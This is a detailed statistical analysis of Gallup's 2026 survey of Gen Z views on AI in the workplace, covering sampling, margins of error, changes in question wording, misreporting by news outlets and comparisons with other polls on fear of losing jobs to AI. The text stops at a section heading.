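# Gen Z concerns about AI, jobs and career prospects in the 2026 Gallup survey

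## The survey, its sample and its margins of error

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that 48% of Gen Z Americans with jobs think the risks of artificial intelligence in the workforce outweigh its benefits. Another 15% think the benefits outweigh the risks, and 37% rate the two as about equal.

Gen Z means people born from 1997 to 2012. They were 14 to 29 years old when Gallup, an American polling company, surveyed them between February 24 and March 4, 2026. The survey was about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which Gallup defined as technology that can create new content "based on what you tell it to do". The published questions refer only to "artificial intelligence", so some respondents may have had something broader in mind.

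The Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures commissioned the poll, according to California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds*. The family behind Walmart runs the foundation, which works on education among other causes. GSV Ventures, a venture capital firm, has a more direct stake in the subject. It manages over $600 million and invests in companies that sell digital learning and workforce skills, including Coursera and the writing tool QuillBot, according to the ASU+GSV Summit, an education-technology conference linked to the firm. Such companies do better when schools and employers spend more on training, and the Gallup report closes by recommending "structured, purposeful AI engagement" to both. The results are mostly unflattering to AI, so it is hard to argue that the sponsors skewed them. If the sponsors' interests influenced the poll, they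 more likely affected the choice of questions, most of which concern learning and schools, with only a few about jobs.

The AI survey belongs to Voices of Gen Z, a series that the foundation and Gallup have run since 2023, according to Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research*. It is a topical survey, which the sponsors released on April 9, and is separate from the series' main annual survey about school, wellbeing and plans for the future. The 2026 annual survey came later and was twice the size of the AI survey. Gallup (2026) questioned 3,199 people for it between May 22 and June 9 and released the results in August.

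### Who answered

Gallup drew its respondents from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 people. The panel is probability-based, meaning that Gallup recruits members by picking households at random by address or telephone number. This random selection makes a margin of error meaningful. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) points out that nobody can calculate one for an opt-in internet panel, whose members volunteer.

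Gallup invites people to its panel at random, but they choose whether to accept. Gallup (2022) put the panel's typical recruitment rate at about 10%, and the typical response rate for a 15-minute survey open for a week at about 40%. At those rates, about 4% of the people Gallup approaches answer a given survey, before allowing for members who have since left the panel. Everyone in this survey is under 30, an age group that leaves the panel at a higher rate than average.

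Weighting corrects some of this. Gallup counts the answers of under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population, usually on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Weighting cannot correct for differences within those groups between people who respond and people who don't. If young people who dislike AI were more willing than their peers to answer a survey about it, the weighted figures would still overstate the dislike. There is no evidence that this happened, but it can't be ruled out from the published material.

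Of the 1,572 respondents, 877 were panel members aged 18 to 29. The other 695, aged 14 to 18, were not members, because Gallup no longer recruits children to the panel. Gallup reached them through adult members who had said that a child of 18 or younger lived in their household, so this part of the sample depends on parents passing the survey on. This weakness affects the results about school more than those about work, since most respondents with jobs were presumably in the older group.

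Gallup gives a margin of error of ±3.6 percentage points at the 95% confidence level for the whole sample. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of error of the true value for the population. The margin is ±5.4 points for the 656 respondents still in K-12 education (kindergarten to the end of high school) and ±4.6 points for the 916 who had left it.

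These margins are wider than they would be for simple random samples of the same size because they include the design effect, the extra uncertainty from weighting. A simple random sample of 1,572 people would have a margin of about ±2.5 points. With the design effect, Gallup's 1,572 interviews give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 740.

Margins of error are larger still for smaller groups, such as respondents with jobs. Gallup published neither the size of that group nor its margin. If two-thirds of the 916 respondents who had left school were working, for example, the margin would be around ±5.6 points. The 48% at the head of this section is therefore much less precise than the ±3.6 points usually quoted in press reports would suggest.

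### Telling a real change from chance

Much of the attention to the 2026 survey focused on changes since the previous year. The comparison figures come from Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, which reports on a web survey conducted from March 6 to 13, 2025. Gallup used the same panel for both surveys and reached teenagers through their parents each time, but the 2025 sample was more than twice as large, with 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 and a margin of error of ±2.4 points.

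A change between two surveys has a margin of its own, which is larger than the margin of either survey, because chance can push one result down and the other up. For independent samples the rule is:

margin on the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

This is the significance test in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding Error and Determining Statistical Significance* (2019), written with margins of error in place of standard errors. Adding the two margins together would require too large a difference, because two samples are seldom both far off in opposite directions. The Census Bureau warns against checking whether the two ranges overlap instead, because that can give the wrong answer.

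Weekly use of AI shows how the rule works. The share of Gen Zers who said they used AI at least weekly rose from 47% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. The margin of error on that change is √(3.6² + 2.4²), or about 4.3 points. The 4-point rise is slightly smaller, so chance alone could have produced it.

The same calculation for each part of the sample gives these thresholds:

| Group | 2025 survey | 2026 survey | Margin on a change |
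|---|---|---|---|
| All Gen Z | 3,465 people, ±2.4 | 1,572 people, ±3.6 | ±4.3 |
| In K-12 education | 1,460 people, ±3.3 | 656 people, ±5.4 | ±6.3 |
| No longer in K-12 education | 2,005 people, ±3.3 | 916 people, ±4.6 | ±5.7 |

Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation describe the 4-point rise in weekly use differently. Gallup calls weekly use "essentially unchanged" in its report and describes it similarly in the headline of its article, *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*. The foundation's press release, *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), treats the 4 points as real growth that has "slowed to a crawl". Another of its pages, *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI* (2026), describes use as "up four points".

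Gallup's wording is safer than the press release's, but the rise only narrowly missed statistical significance. At the 90% confidence level, which the Census Bureau uses for its published margins, the threshold drops to about 3.6 points and the rise would be significant. Rounding adds further uncertainty, because figures published as 47% and 51% could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points apart. The surveys are consistent with anything from a tiny fall in weekly use to a rise of about 8 points, so they do not prove that use stood still. The press release's claim that growth slowed would need a third, earlier survey to support it.

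The 51% of Gen Zers who used AI at least weekly included 22% who used it daily and 29% who used it weekly. Another 11% used it monthly, 20% used it once every few months, and 19% never used it. A year earlier, 19% used it daily and 28% weekly. K-12 students were more likely than older Gen Zers to use AI at least weekly (56% to 48%). The rule for comparing two surveys also works for two separate groups within one survey. Here it gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 8-point gap is probably real. Gallup also reports higher use among men than women (54% to 50%). If the sample was about half male, the margin for that comparison is also around 7 points, so the 4-point gap is too small to rely on.

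The rule gives the widest margin of error, which applies to results near 50%. The true margin shrinks as a result moves toward 0% or 100%, and is about a fifth smaller for a result near 20%. Large shifts, such as the 14-point drop in excitement about AI, exceed the margin however it is calculated.

The rule also assumes that the samples are independent. Gallup drew both from one panel and does not say whether anyone was in both. Repeat respondents would normally make the margin on a change smaller, since people tend to answer as they did before, so the 4.3-point margin is, if anything, too large.

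Part of any change between the 2025 and 2026 surveys may come from Gen Z getting older rather than from a new view of AI. Both surveys covered the same birth years, so the group was a year older in the second, and some of its members had left school or started work in the meantime.

### What Gallup asked about work

Five questions in the 2026 report are about work or careers, and only two of them were asked of people with jobs.

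| Subject of the question | Who answered |
|---|---|
| Whether AI's risks in the workforce outweigh its benefits, equal them or fall short of them | Gen Zers with jobs |
| Whether they would most trust work done by AI alone, by a person using AI, or by a person without it | Gen Zers with jobs |
| Whether AI tools can help them get work done faster | All Gen Zers |
| Whether they will need to know how to use AI in their future job or career | K-12 students |
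| Whether they had discussed AI's importance for future careers with their parents | K-12 students who had talked to their parents about AI |

The 48% comes from the first of these, the risk-benefit question. It is the report's closest measure of fear about jobs, but respondents decide for themselves what counts as a risk.

Gallup published no question on displacement, meaning losing a current job because AI does the work, or on lost opportunity, where a young person is not hired or finds fewer openings because AI does what beginners used to do. It also has no figure for how many young workers face an AI mandate, an employer's requirement that staff use AI tools. The 2025 report covered how often Gen Z workers used AI for their jobs, whether their employers allowed it and how clear the rules were, but not whether employers required it. None of these workplace questions appears in the 2026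 report.

Right after reporting the 48% figure, Gallup remarks that people often discuss AI as a possible disruptor of entry-level jobs, which young workers disproportionately hold. Gallup offers this as background, and the survey didn't ask respondents about it. The foundation went further in its press release, putting "Workplace Fears Mount" in the headline.

The full questionnaire was almost certainly longer than the published report shows. The foundation's page gives results that the report leaves out, including that 78% of Gen Zers think schools should allow AI in the classroom. *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026), an interview in the trade publication *Education Week* with Zach Hrynowski, a lead author of the report, adds that 41% of K-12 students believe all or most of their classmates use AI for schoolwork when they are not supposed to. Hrynowski also said that workplaces had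 become more likely to adopt policies on using AI, but the 2026 report has no figure for that. Gallup may have repeated its 2025 questions about employers' rules and left out the answers, or Hrynowski may have been drawing on other Gallup polls of workers.

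## What young workers said about AI's risks and benefits at work

When Gallup asked employed Gen Zers which of three statements came closest to their opinion, 48% chose the one saying that AI's risks in the workforce outweigh its potential benefits, 15% that the benefits outweigh the risks, and 37% that the two are about equal. The published results include no follow-up question about which risks respondents had in mind.

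Gallup's 2026 report gives figures for the previous year as well: 37% of young workers saw more risk than benefit in AI at work and 20% saw more benefit than risk, which leaves about 43% who called the two equal. The first group outnumbered the second by a little under two to one in 2025 and by more than three to one in 2026.

### Whether the two surveys asked the same question

Gallup's two reports print the question differently:

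| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | "in the workplace", in the question | "in the workforce", in each answer |
| Description of the risks | "potential risks" | "risks" |
| Group named under the chart | Gen Z adults | Employed Gen Zers |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 36% | 48% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 20% | 15% |

Gallup reported the 2025 figure as 36% that year but as 37% a year later, and doesn't explain the change. It may have recalculated the result for a slightly different group, for example by leaving out people who skipped the question. The discrepancy makes little difference to the rise since 2025, which is 12 points from 36% or 11 points from 37%.

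The chart labels could matter more. The 2025 label, "Gen Z adults", might include people without jobs, but Gallup's text describes the same results as the views of Gen Z workers, so the label is probably imprecise. The 2026 label, "Employed Gen Zers", might include a 16-year-old with a weekend job, whom the 2025 label would leave out. If the 2026 figure includes working teenagers, they probably lowered it, because Gallup found in 2025 that K-12 students were more likely to feel excited than anxious about AI, while adults were more likely to feel anxious.

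The change from "workplace" to "workforce" could have pushed the figure up. A question about AI in the workplace brings to mind the tools in one's own office or shop and the mistakes they make. A question about AI in the workforce may make a young person think of the whole job market, including how many jobs there will be and who will get them. Someone with no complaint about AI in their own office could still see large risks in the job market. The 2026 answer options also dropped the word "potential" from the risks but kept it for the benefits, which makes the risks sound more certain.

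Gallup seems to treat the two words as interchangeable, since its 2026 report uses "workplace" when summarizing this result and "workforce" in the chart. The questionnaire may even have been identical in both years, with the difference introduced only when the charts were prepared. If the wording did change, Gallup could measure its effect by giving each version to a random half of one sample, but it has not published such a test.

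The change in wording is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because opinion also became more negative on questions that Gallup asked the same way in both years. The share of respondents who said AI made them excited fell by 14 points, and the share who said it made them hopeful fell by 9. The share who thought AI tools could help them work faster fell by 10 points, to 56%.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the 11-point rise. The margin of error on the change would be about 7 points if two-thirds of the respondents who had left school had jobs in both years, and about 8 points if half did. The rise would fall within the margin only if about a quarter or fewer had jobs, which is implausible for people of that age. This arithmetic supports the Walton Family Foundation's description of the rise as "significant" in its press release.

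The changes in the other two answers are too small to rely on. The share who saw more benefit fell 5 points and the share who answered "about equal" fell 6, both just within their margins of error (roughly 5.5 and close to 7 points, respectively). More young workers saw AI as a net risk than a year earlier, but it is unclear how many of those who changed their minds had previously seen more benefit. It is also unclear whether those who see a net risk are now a majority, because with a margin of 5.6 points, their true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 54%.

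### Trust in work done with AI

When Gallup asked employed Gen Zers which work they would trust more, 69% chose work done by a person without AI, 28% chose work done by a person using AI, and 3% chose work done by AI alone. In Gallup's 2025 survey, the shares were 64%, about a third, and 3%.

The 5-point rise in the share giving the human-only answer is within the margin of error. If two-thirds of those out of school had jobs, the margin on this change would be about 6.5 points. Even if all of them had jobs in both years, the margin would still be slightly above 5 points. Gallup accordingly describes the trust findings as "similar to last year's".

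In *Gen Z Workers Pick Human-Only Output Over AI-Assisted*, an article for the trade site Search Engine Journal, Southern interprets the same results as a widening gap. His 2025 figures are 65%, 32% and 3%, so the gap between human-only and AI-assisted work grew from 33 points to 41. That 8-point increase could easily be due to chance. Because nearly everyone chose one of those two answers, a one-point shift from one to the other changes the gap by two points, which also doubles the margin of error, to about 13 points.

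Southern also points out that the question measures which option workers prefer, not how much they trust each one. A worker may find AI-assisted work acceptable and still prefer work done by a human alone.

A worker who prefers work done by humans may or may not fear losing their job. One might feel secure, assuming that no employer would replace good work with bad. Another might distrust AI just as much but expect the boss to use it anyway because it is cheaper.

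The answers to the trust question are weak evidence that worry about faulty output was not the main reason perceived risk rose. If it had been, trust in AI-assisted work should have fallen noticeably too, and there is no clear sign that it did. The evidence is weak because the margin of error is so wide that the true rise in preference for human-only work could be anywhere from zero to more than 10 points.

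### What workers may have meant by risk

A worker who thinks AI is risky could be worried about at least five things. Two of them, displacement and lost opportunity, concern whether people have work at all. Someone in a secure job could instead worry about poor output, losing skills by relying on AI, or what happens to private data.

Young workers who tell Gallup that AI's risks in the workforce outweigh its benefits may have different risks in mind, as three invented examples show. A 27-year-old who processes insurance claims has watched software take over the simple cases and expects it to take over the rest and replace her. A 23-year-old with a design degree works in a coffee shop. His current job isn't about to be automated, but he keeps finding fewer junior design jobs to apply for. A 25-year-old pharmacy technician feels secure because her employer is short of staff, but she worries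 that an AI-written summary will give the wrong dose for a patient.

More accurate AI would reassure the pharmacy technician but alarm the claims processor. A promise by employers not to lay anyone off would help the claims processor, but it could hurt the design graduate if companies that can't cut staff hire fewer beginners.

Gallup's 48% figure covers only employed Gen Zers. It includes a graduate working in a coffee shop but leaves out young people who looked for work and found none. Those young people have the most reason to worry about lost opportunity.

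Young people describe a similar mix of worries in *ai anxiety core 🫠*, an article in The Up and Up, a publication about Gen Z. The publication asked its community what older generations don't understand about young people's experience with AI. A 19-year-old in New York mentioned how AI is affecting "my ability to get hired", an 18-year-old in Ohio said it is "making people dumb", and a 19-year-old in Pennsylvania objected that it is "taking our data, water, and resources". Another person pointed out that it makes mistakes. These replies show a range of worries but not how common each one is. The Walton Family Foundation supports the author's work.

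Other surveys suggest that the worry about skills is widespread. In a survey led by the Wharton business school, nearly 80% of Gen Z said AI was making people lazier (reported in Rogelberg, *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*). In a workplace survey, 46% of Gen Z workers said AI was making them "dumber", compared with 39% of all workers (cited in Stewart and Tanner, 2026, *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*).

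Using AI can also carry a social risk. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) describes a survey by the firm Seramount of more than 1,800 U.S. white-collar workers, in which Gen Z workers were far less eager than older colleagues to build AI skills. Lin writes that research gives some support to their fear of being stigmatized for using AI. A worker with that fear could call AI risky without expecting it to replace anyone.

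Many respondents may have had little experience of AI at work. In 2025, only 30% of Gen Z adults used it for their jobs at least once a month, and Gallup (2025) reported in a press release that 29% believed AI did not exist for their work. Respondents with little experience of it were presumably thinking about other people's jobs, the future or AI in general, rather than AI's errors in their own jobs.

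### From output quality to jobs

In 2025, Gallup presented the 36% as part of a key finding on concerns about AI-produced work, and suggested that for many workers the perceived risks "may relate to the quality of output". The same chart included a question about whether AI should be used only if it makes fewer mistakes than a human, only if it makes none, or never.

In 2026 the emphasis moved to jobs. Gallup's report followed the 48% with a remark about entry-level roles, and much of the coverage emphasized jobs more heavily. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup's Zach Hrynowski suggested that dimming prospects for entry-level workers may be driving Gen Z's anger. WIBC's *From Hype to Hesitation* linked the change in mood to headlines about layoffs and automation. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a New York Times report, described the risk-benefit result accurately, but only after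 saying that anger seemed to stem from shrinking opportunities for beginners. Hrynowski's theory was about anger, which Gallup measured with a separate question, not about the 48%.

Stewart and Tanner, writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, tied the 48% figure to jobs most directly. They listed it under the heading "Job displacement" as one of several survey results reflecting young people's concerns about the job market. They also included the 69% who prefer human-only work, although that question was about which work people trust.

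Workers' main worry may have shifted from bad output to lost jobs between the two surveys, which would fit the weak clue from the trust question. But Gallup published no question in either year that would show this shift, and the change in explanation is not evidence that workers meant something different.

### Errors in news reports

Several outlets applied the 48% to the wrong group. K-12 Dive and Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*, republished from the nonprofit news site The 74, gave it as a share of "respondents". Fortune (2026) wrote "Nearly 48% of Gen Z", and Futurism's *Usually, Young People Embrace New Technology* gave it as a share of "young people".

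Nearly half of all respondents would be about 750 people. But if two-thirds of those who had left school were working, only about 610 people answered this question, and roughly 290 of them, less than a fifth of the whole sample, chose "risks outweigh benefits".

The figure for everyone surveyed would probably have been lower than 48%, because students tend to worry less about AI. For example, K-12 Dive reported that 74% of K-12 students thought AI designed to complete tasks faster was likely to make learning more difficult, compared with 83% of Gen Z adults.

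Other reports left out that the question was about AI in the workplace. Piedmont Exedra's *Gen Z reports more negativity about AI, flat usage in survey* (2026) did not mention work when it reported that almost half of respondents said AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Gizmodo's *Gen Z’s Use of AI Is Plateauing as Youth Feel Less Hopeful* correctly referred to working young adults, but it also left out the workplace and combined those who saw more risk with those who saw risks and benefits as equal. It placed the result straight after a passage about threats to young people's careers. Gizmodo then presented the trust figures as the views of respondents in general, although they came only from workers.

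Route Fifty also wrote that respondents were "citing concerns" about their professional opportunities, but Gallup's published report includes no question about that. Fortune used the 48% in a passage about why teenagers find AI fake and think it devalues art. Writers used one answer from young workers to support claims about both art and job displacement.

The most common mistake is to attribute these workers' answers to Gen Z as a whole. A word or two is enough to avoid it, as in Southern's "employed Gen Zers" and The Up and Up's "Gen Z employees".

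### The 48% as a measure of job fear

Answers to the risk-benefit question are good evidence that young workers view AI at work mostly negatively, and more negatively than before. The answers don't show what share of young workers fear losing their jobs, or even set a maximum or minimum for that share.

The 48% of young workers who chose "risks outweigh benefits" is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the share who fear losing their own jobs to AI. The share could be higher because a worker could expect AI to take her job and still answer "about equal" if she thinks it will make medicine better or other people's work less tedious. The 37% who gave that answer may include many such workers. The share could also be lower. Some of the 48% surely had job loss in mind, but the answers don't show how many, and those workers may have been worried about jobs in the country rather than their own.

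In other research, conducted with Bentley University, Gallup reports separately whether Americans think AI does more harm than good and whether they expect it to reduce the number of jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup question that is much more directly about job displacement, on which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete.

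## What polls found when they asked about job loss directly

About three-quarters of young American adults expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, but only about a third of workers under 45 worry that technology will make their own job obsolete. The first figure measures national job fear, and the second is one of several measures of personal job fear. One poll also asked young adults whether they or someone they knew had already lost a job because of AI.

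### Expecting fewer jobs in the country

Between June 22 and 28, 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 U.S. adults whether, over the next 20 years, AI would lead to more jobs in the country, fewer jobs or not much difference. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

Gallup asks a similar question about the next 10 years in its research with Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 75% of adults aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs, up from 62% in 2025. Over the same year, the share who expected AI to increase the number fell from 14% to 5%.

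The results for other age groups show whether young adults are unusual:

| Poll and horizon | Age group | Expected fewer jobs, earlier poll | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 20 years (2024 and 2026) | 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| | 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| | 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| | 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 |
| | All adults | 64% | 71% | +7 |
| Bentley-Gallup, 10 years (2025 and 2026) | 18–29 | 62% | 75% | +13 |
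| | 45–59 | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| | All adults | 73% | 79% | +6 |

Young adults are not unusually pessimistic. In Pew's survey they are within a point of everyone else under 65, and in Gallup's they are 9 points below people aged 45 to 59. But their views have changed quickly. Two years ago they were more hopeful than middle-aged Americans, and now they are as pessimistic or nearly so.

The 12-point rise in Pew's survey is probably too large to be chance. Even if only 400 of its respondents were under 30 in each year, the margin of error on the change would be about 9 points. It is less certain that young adults' views changed faster than other people's, because the 4-point gap between their rise and the 8-point rise among people aged 30 to 49 is well within the margin of error. The main evidence for a faster change is that two pollsters found the same pattern.

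More adults expected job losses within 10 years (79%) than within 20 (71%). Part of the reason may be that Pew, which asked about 20 years, let people say they were not sure, and 14% did. Among Pew respondents who gave a view, about 83% expected fewer jobs.

### Worrying about one's own job

Gallup has two recent measures of personal job fear, and they give different results. From February 4 to 19, 2026, it asked 23,717 employed adults from the Gallup Panel how likely it was that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their current job within five years. *‘I don’t need help’*, an Associated Press article (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), reports that 18% called this very or somewhat likely, up from 15% in 2025. The margin of error is ±0.9 points, so the rise is probably real if the 2025 sample was roughly as large. The article doesn't break the results down by age.

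In a much smaller Gallup (2026) poll, 27% of workers said they worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% in 2025 and 13% in 2017, when Gallup first asked. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone between August 3 and 24, and 507 of them had full-time or part-time jobs.

Workers' fear of losing their own jobs did not necessarily grow by 9 points between February and August, because the questions differed. A worker can worry about losing a job without thinking it likely, and the August question had no five-year limit.

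In August, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 were worried about losing their jobs because of technology, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the 15-point gap would be at most 12 points, so the gap is probably real.

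Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report that relays the same agency, adds that the share of workers aged 18 to 44 who were worried had risen 8 points since 2025 and 24 points since 2017. That would put the share at about 26% in 2025 and 10% in 2017. Since 13% of all workers were worried in 2017, younger workers must have been slightly less worried than older ones then.

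The age gap seems to have opened around the time ChatGPT appeared, in late 2022. In 2021, 17% of workers aged 18 to 34 were worried, the same share as workers aged 35 to 54, according to HR Dive. By August 2023, almost three in ten of the younger group and just over one in five of the older group were worried. Both groups were small, because Gallup (2023) interviewed only 1,014 adults that year and not all of them had jobs.

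The group aged 18 to 44 is a poor stand-in for Gen Z because it includes people born in the early 1980s. The 2023 figures suggest that the youngest workers may be more worried than the group as a whole, but the 2026 reports don't divide the group into narrower age ranges.

When Gallup asked workers in August about other threats, 33% worried about cuts to their benefits, 24% about a layoff and 21% about cuts to their pay or hours. About as many workers now worry about technology making their job obsolete as about being laid off for any reason.

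### Job prospects and financial security

Gallup asked these personal questions only of people with jobs, so the results leave out most students and anyone still looking for work. The Harvard Youth Poll, which Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP) runs twice a year, covers Americans aged 18 to 29 whether or not they work.

In the latest Harvard poll, 64% of respondents said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). Between September 30 and October 7, 2026, the pollsters surveyed 2,024 people from a probability-based panel, with a margin of error of ±2.61 points. Peck and Talev (2026) report in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* that more respondents named rising prices (79%), the power of large corporations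 (68%) and trade wars (68%) as serious threats.

The 64% only partly measures personal job fear. AI could also damage a young person's finances by replacing a parent or spouse, or by increasing competition for the remaining jobs. The word "serious" may also cover a wide range of concern. Harvard IOP's spring 2026 *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) counted both "very serious" and "somewhat serious" answers in its total for "serious" threats to the country. If the pollsters used the same scale in the fall, some of the 64% were only moderately concerned.

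Harvard's fall 2025 poll came closer to measuring young adults' fears about their own jobs. Between November 3 and 7, the pollsters asked 2,040 young adults how much of a threat AI was "to your job prospects", without specifying a time frame. In Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025), 26% called AI a major threat, 33% a minor threat and 23% no threat, while 16% didn't know.

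Harvard IOP's summary of its poll results, *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), reports that 59% of respondents see AI as a threat to their job prospects. That figure combines "major" and "minor" threats, and more than half of the 59% chose "minor". More respondents called AI a threat than outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%).

The 2025 poll also asked whether advances in AI would create more opportunities for respondents or take more away. 44% expected to lose opportunities and 14% expected to gain them. College graduates were more likely than people without a degree to expect either a loss (49% to 42%) or a gain (18% to 11%).

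The 59% in 2025 and the 64% in 2026 come from different questions, one about job prospects and the other about financial security. The answer options probably differed too, so the two figures don't show a 5-point rise.

Young people are also much more likely to express concern about jobs when a pollster asks about them. In the spring 2026 edition, 70% of students at four-year colleges thought their classmates would find it hard to get a permanent job. That question was about the economy and did not mention AI. But when the pollsters asked all respondents to name in their own words the national issue that concerned them most, only 1% named jobs or unemployment.

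### How many say AI has already cost someone a job

From July 29 to August 4, 2026, the news site Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 whether they or anyone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that 3% said they had lost a job this way, 24% said they knew someone who had, and 61% said they knew no one who had.

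The 3% represents about 32 people. Chance alone could move it by about a point in either direction, and people's mistakes about why they lost a job could matter more. If 1% of young adults had lost a job to AI and 2% of the rest wrongly believed they had, the poll would still show 3%. Employers don't always explain their decisions, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, made a similar point about blame, saying "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause."

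The 24% sounds like evidence of widespread job loss, but a small number of cases can produce it. Suppose 1% of people have lost a job to AI, and each respondent knows 27 people well enough to have heard about it. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of the 27 has lost a job to AI is 0.99 multiplied by itself 27 times, or about 76%. The other 24% of respondents would know at least one case. The general formula is:

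share who know a case = 1 − (1 − rate of job loss)^(number of people known)

The same 24% could come from very different rates of job loss, depending on how many people each respondent knows:

| People each respondent knows | Share of people who lost a job to AI | Share of respondents who know a case |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3% | 24% |
| 27 | 1% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.27% | 24% |

If the true rate were 3% and each respondent knew 27 people, about 56% would know someone affected, far more than the poll found. So either the true rate is lower than 3%, or respondents were thinking of the few people whose job losses they would hear about.

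Layoffs tend to come in clusters, so real cases are not independent. If a company replaces a whole customer service team, some people may know several of those who lost their jobs, while most know none. With clustering, a 1% rate would lead fewer than 24% of respondents to know a case, so the true rate could be somewhat higher than the formula implies. Wrongly attributing job losses to AI would have the opposite effect. Talev notes that research suggests the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller than respondents believe.

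These answers also leave out lost opportunity, since someone who was never hired hasn't lost a job. In the same poll, 78% said they would find it very or somewhat difficult to get a job today, but that question was not about AI.

### Why national fear is higher than personal fear

A Fox News poll from March 2026 also found this gap, so differences between pollsters can't fully explain it. About six in ten registered voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years. Yet O'Brien and Sanders report that about seven in ten voters with jobs were "not very" or "not at all" concerned that AI could eliminate their current job. The poll covered voters of all ages, so the gap among young adults could be larger or smaller.

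People can consistently hold both views. If everyone in the country correctly believed AI would eliminate 10% of jobs, they would all tell a pollster they expected fewer jobs, but only a tenth of workers would lose theirs. Pew and Gallup asked whether the number of jobs would fall, not by how much, so a person who expected a small decline gave the same answer as one who expected mass unemployment. The personal figures are low only by comparison. If the 18% of workers who think their job is likely to disappear within five years were right, nearly one job in five would be gone.

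The time horizons also differ. Pew asked about the next 20 years, while the Bentley-Gallup survey covered 10 and Gallup's workforce survey covered five. A 24-year-old accountant might reasonably feel safe for five years but not for 20.

Asking people about their current job also misses their worry about lost opportunities. A design graduate working in a coffee shop might count among those worried about jobs nationally and in Harvard's figure for job prospects, but not in Gallup's figure for current jobs. This may partly explain why Harvard's 59% is so much higher than the 34% in Gallup's August poll, although Harvard's figure also includes people who saw only a minor threat.

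People may also judge their own jobs differently from other people's. A nurse knows which parts of her work a computer can't do, but may know about accounting mainly from headlines about automation. Some people are also more optimistic about themselves than about others, which psychologists call optimism bias. The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

### Comparison with the Gen Z survey

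A change in wording from "workplace" to "workforce" might have inflated the rise in perceived risk in the Gen Z results, but the Bentley-Gallup survey makes it less likely that the new wording produced the rise. In that survey, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. The share of employed Gen Zers who said AI's risks in the workforce outweigh its benefits also rose 11 points, from almost the same starting point. The comparison is limited because the Bentley-Gallup question is about society in general, not work, and Gallup conducted both surveys.

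The same survey also shows that people can expect AI to destroy jobs without seeing it as harmful on balance. Among adults aged 18 to 29, 75% expected fewer jobs, but only 47% said AI does more harm than good. At least 28% therefore expected fewer jobs but did not say AI does more harm than good. The 48% in the Gen Z survey could likewise leave out many people who expect job losses.

The 48% may overstate how many Gen Z workers fear for their own jobs. If they worried at the same rate as all workers under 45, about 34% would fear that technology could make their job obsolete. At least 14% of employed Gen Zers would then see more risk than benefit in AI at work without having that fear. The estimate is rough because it combines two surveys taken about five months apart and treats people in their thirties and early forties as typical of Gen Z.

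## Whether job fears explain the rise in anger

The share of Gen Zers who said AI made them angry rose from 22% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski suspects that worry about entry-level jobs caused the increase. His explanation is plausible, but Gallup has published no results that connect anger to jobs.

Gallup asked respondents how far they agreed that AI made them curious, anxious, angry, excited or hopeful. These are the shares who agreed or strongly agreed:

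| Feeling | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Change | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Not measured | 49% | – | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 | 38% | 2% |

Anger, excitement and hopefulness all changed by at least twice the 4.3 points that chance could easily produce. Anxiety may have risen or fallen by a few points, or not changed at all. Hrynowski told Walsh that anger and anxiety were now "the most prevalent emotions", but they were the most common only if curiosity, which more respondents felt about AI, is left out.

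### The argument for job fears

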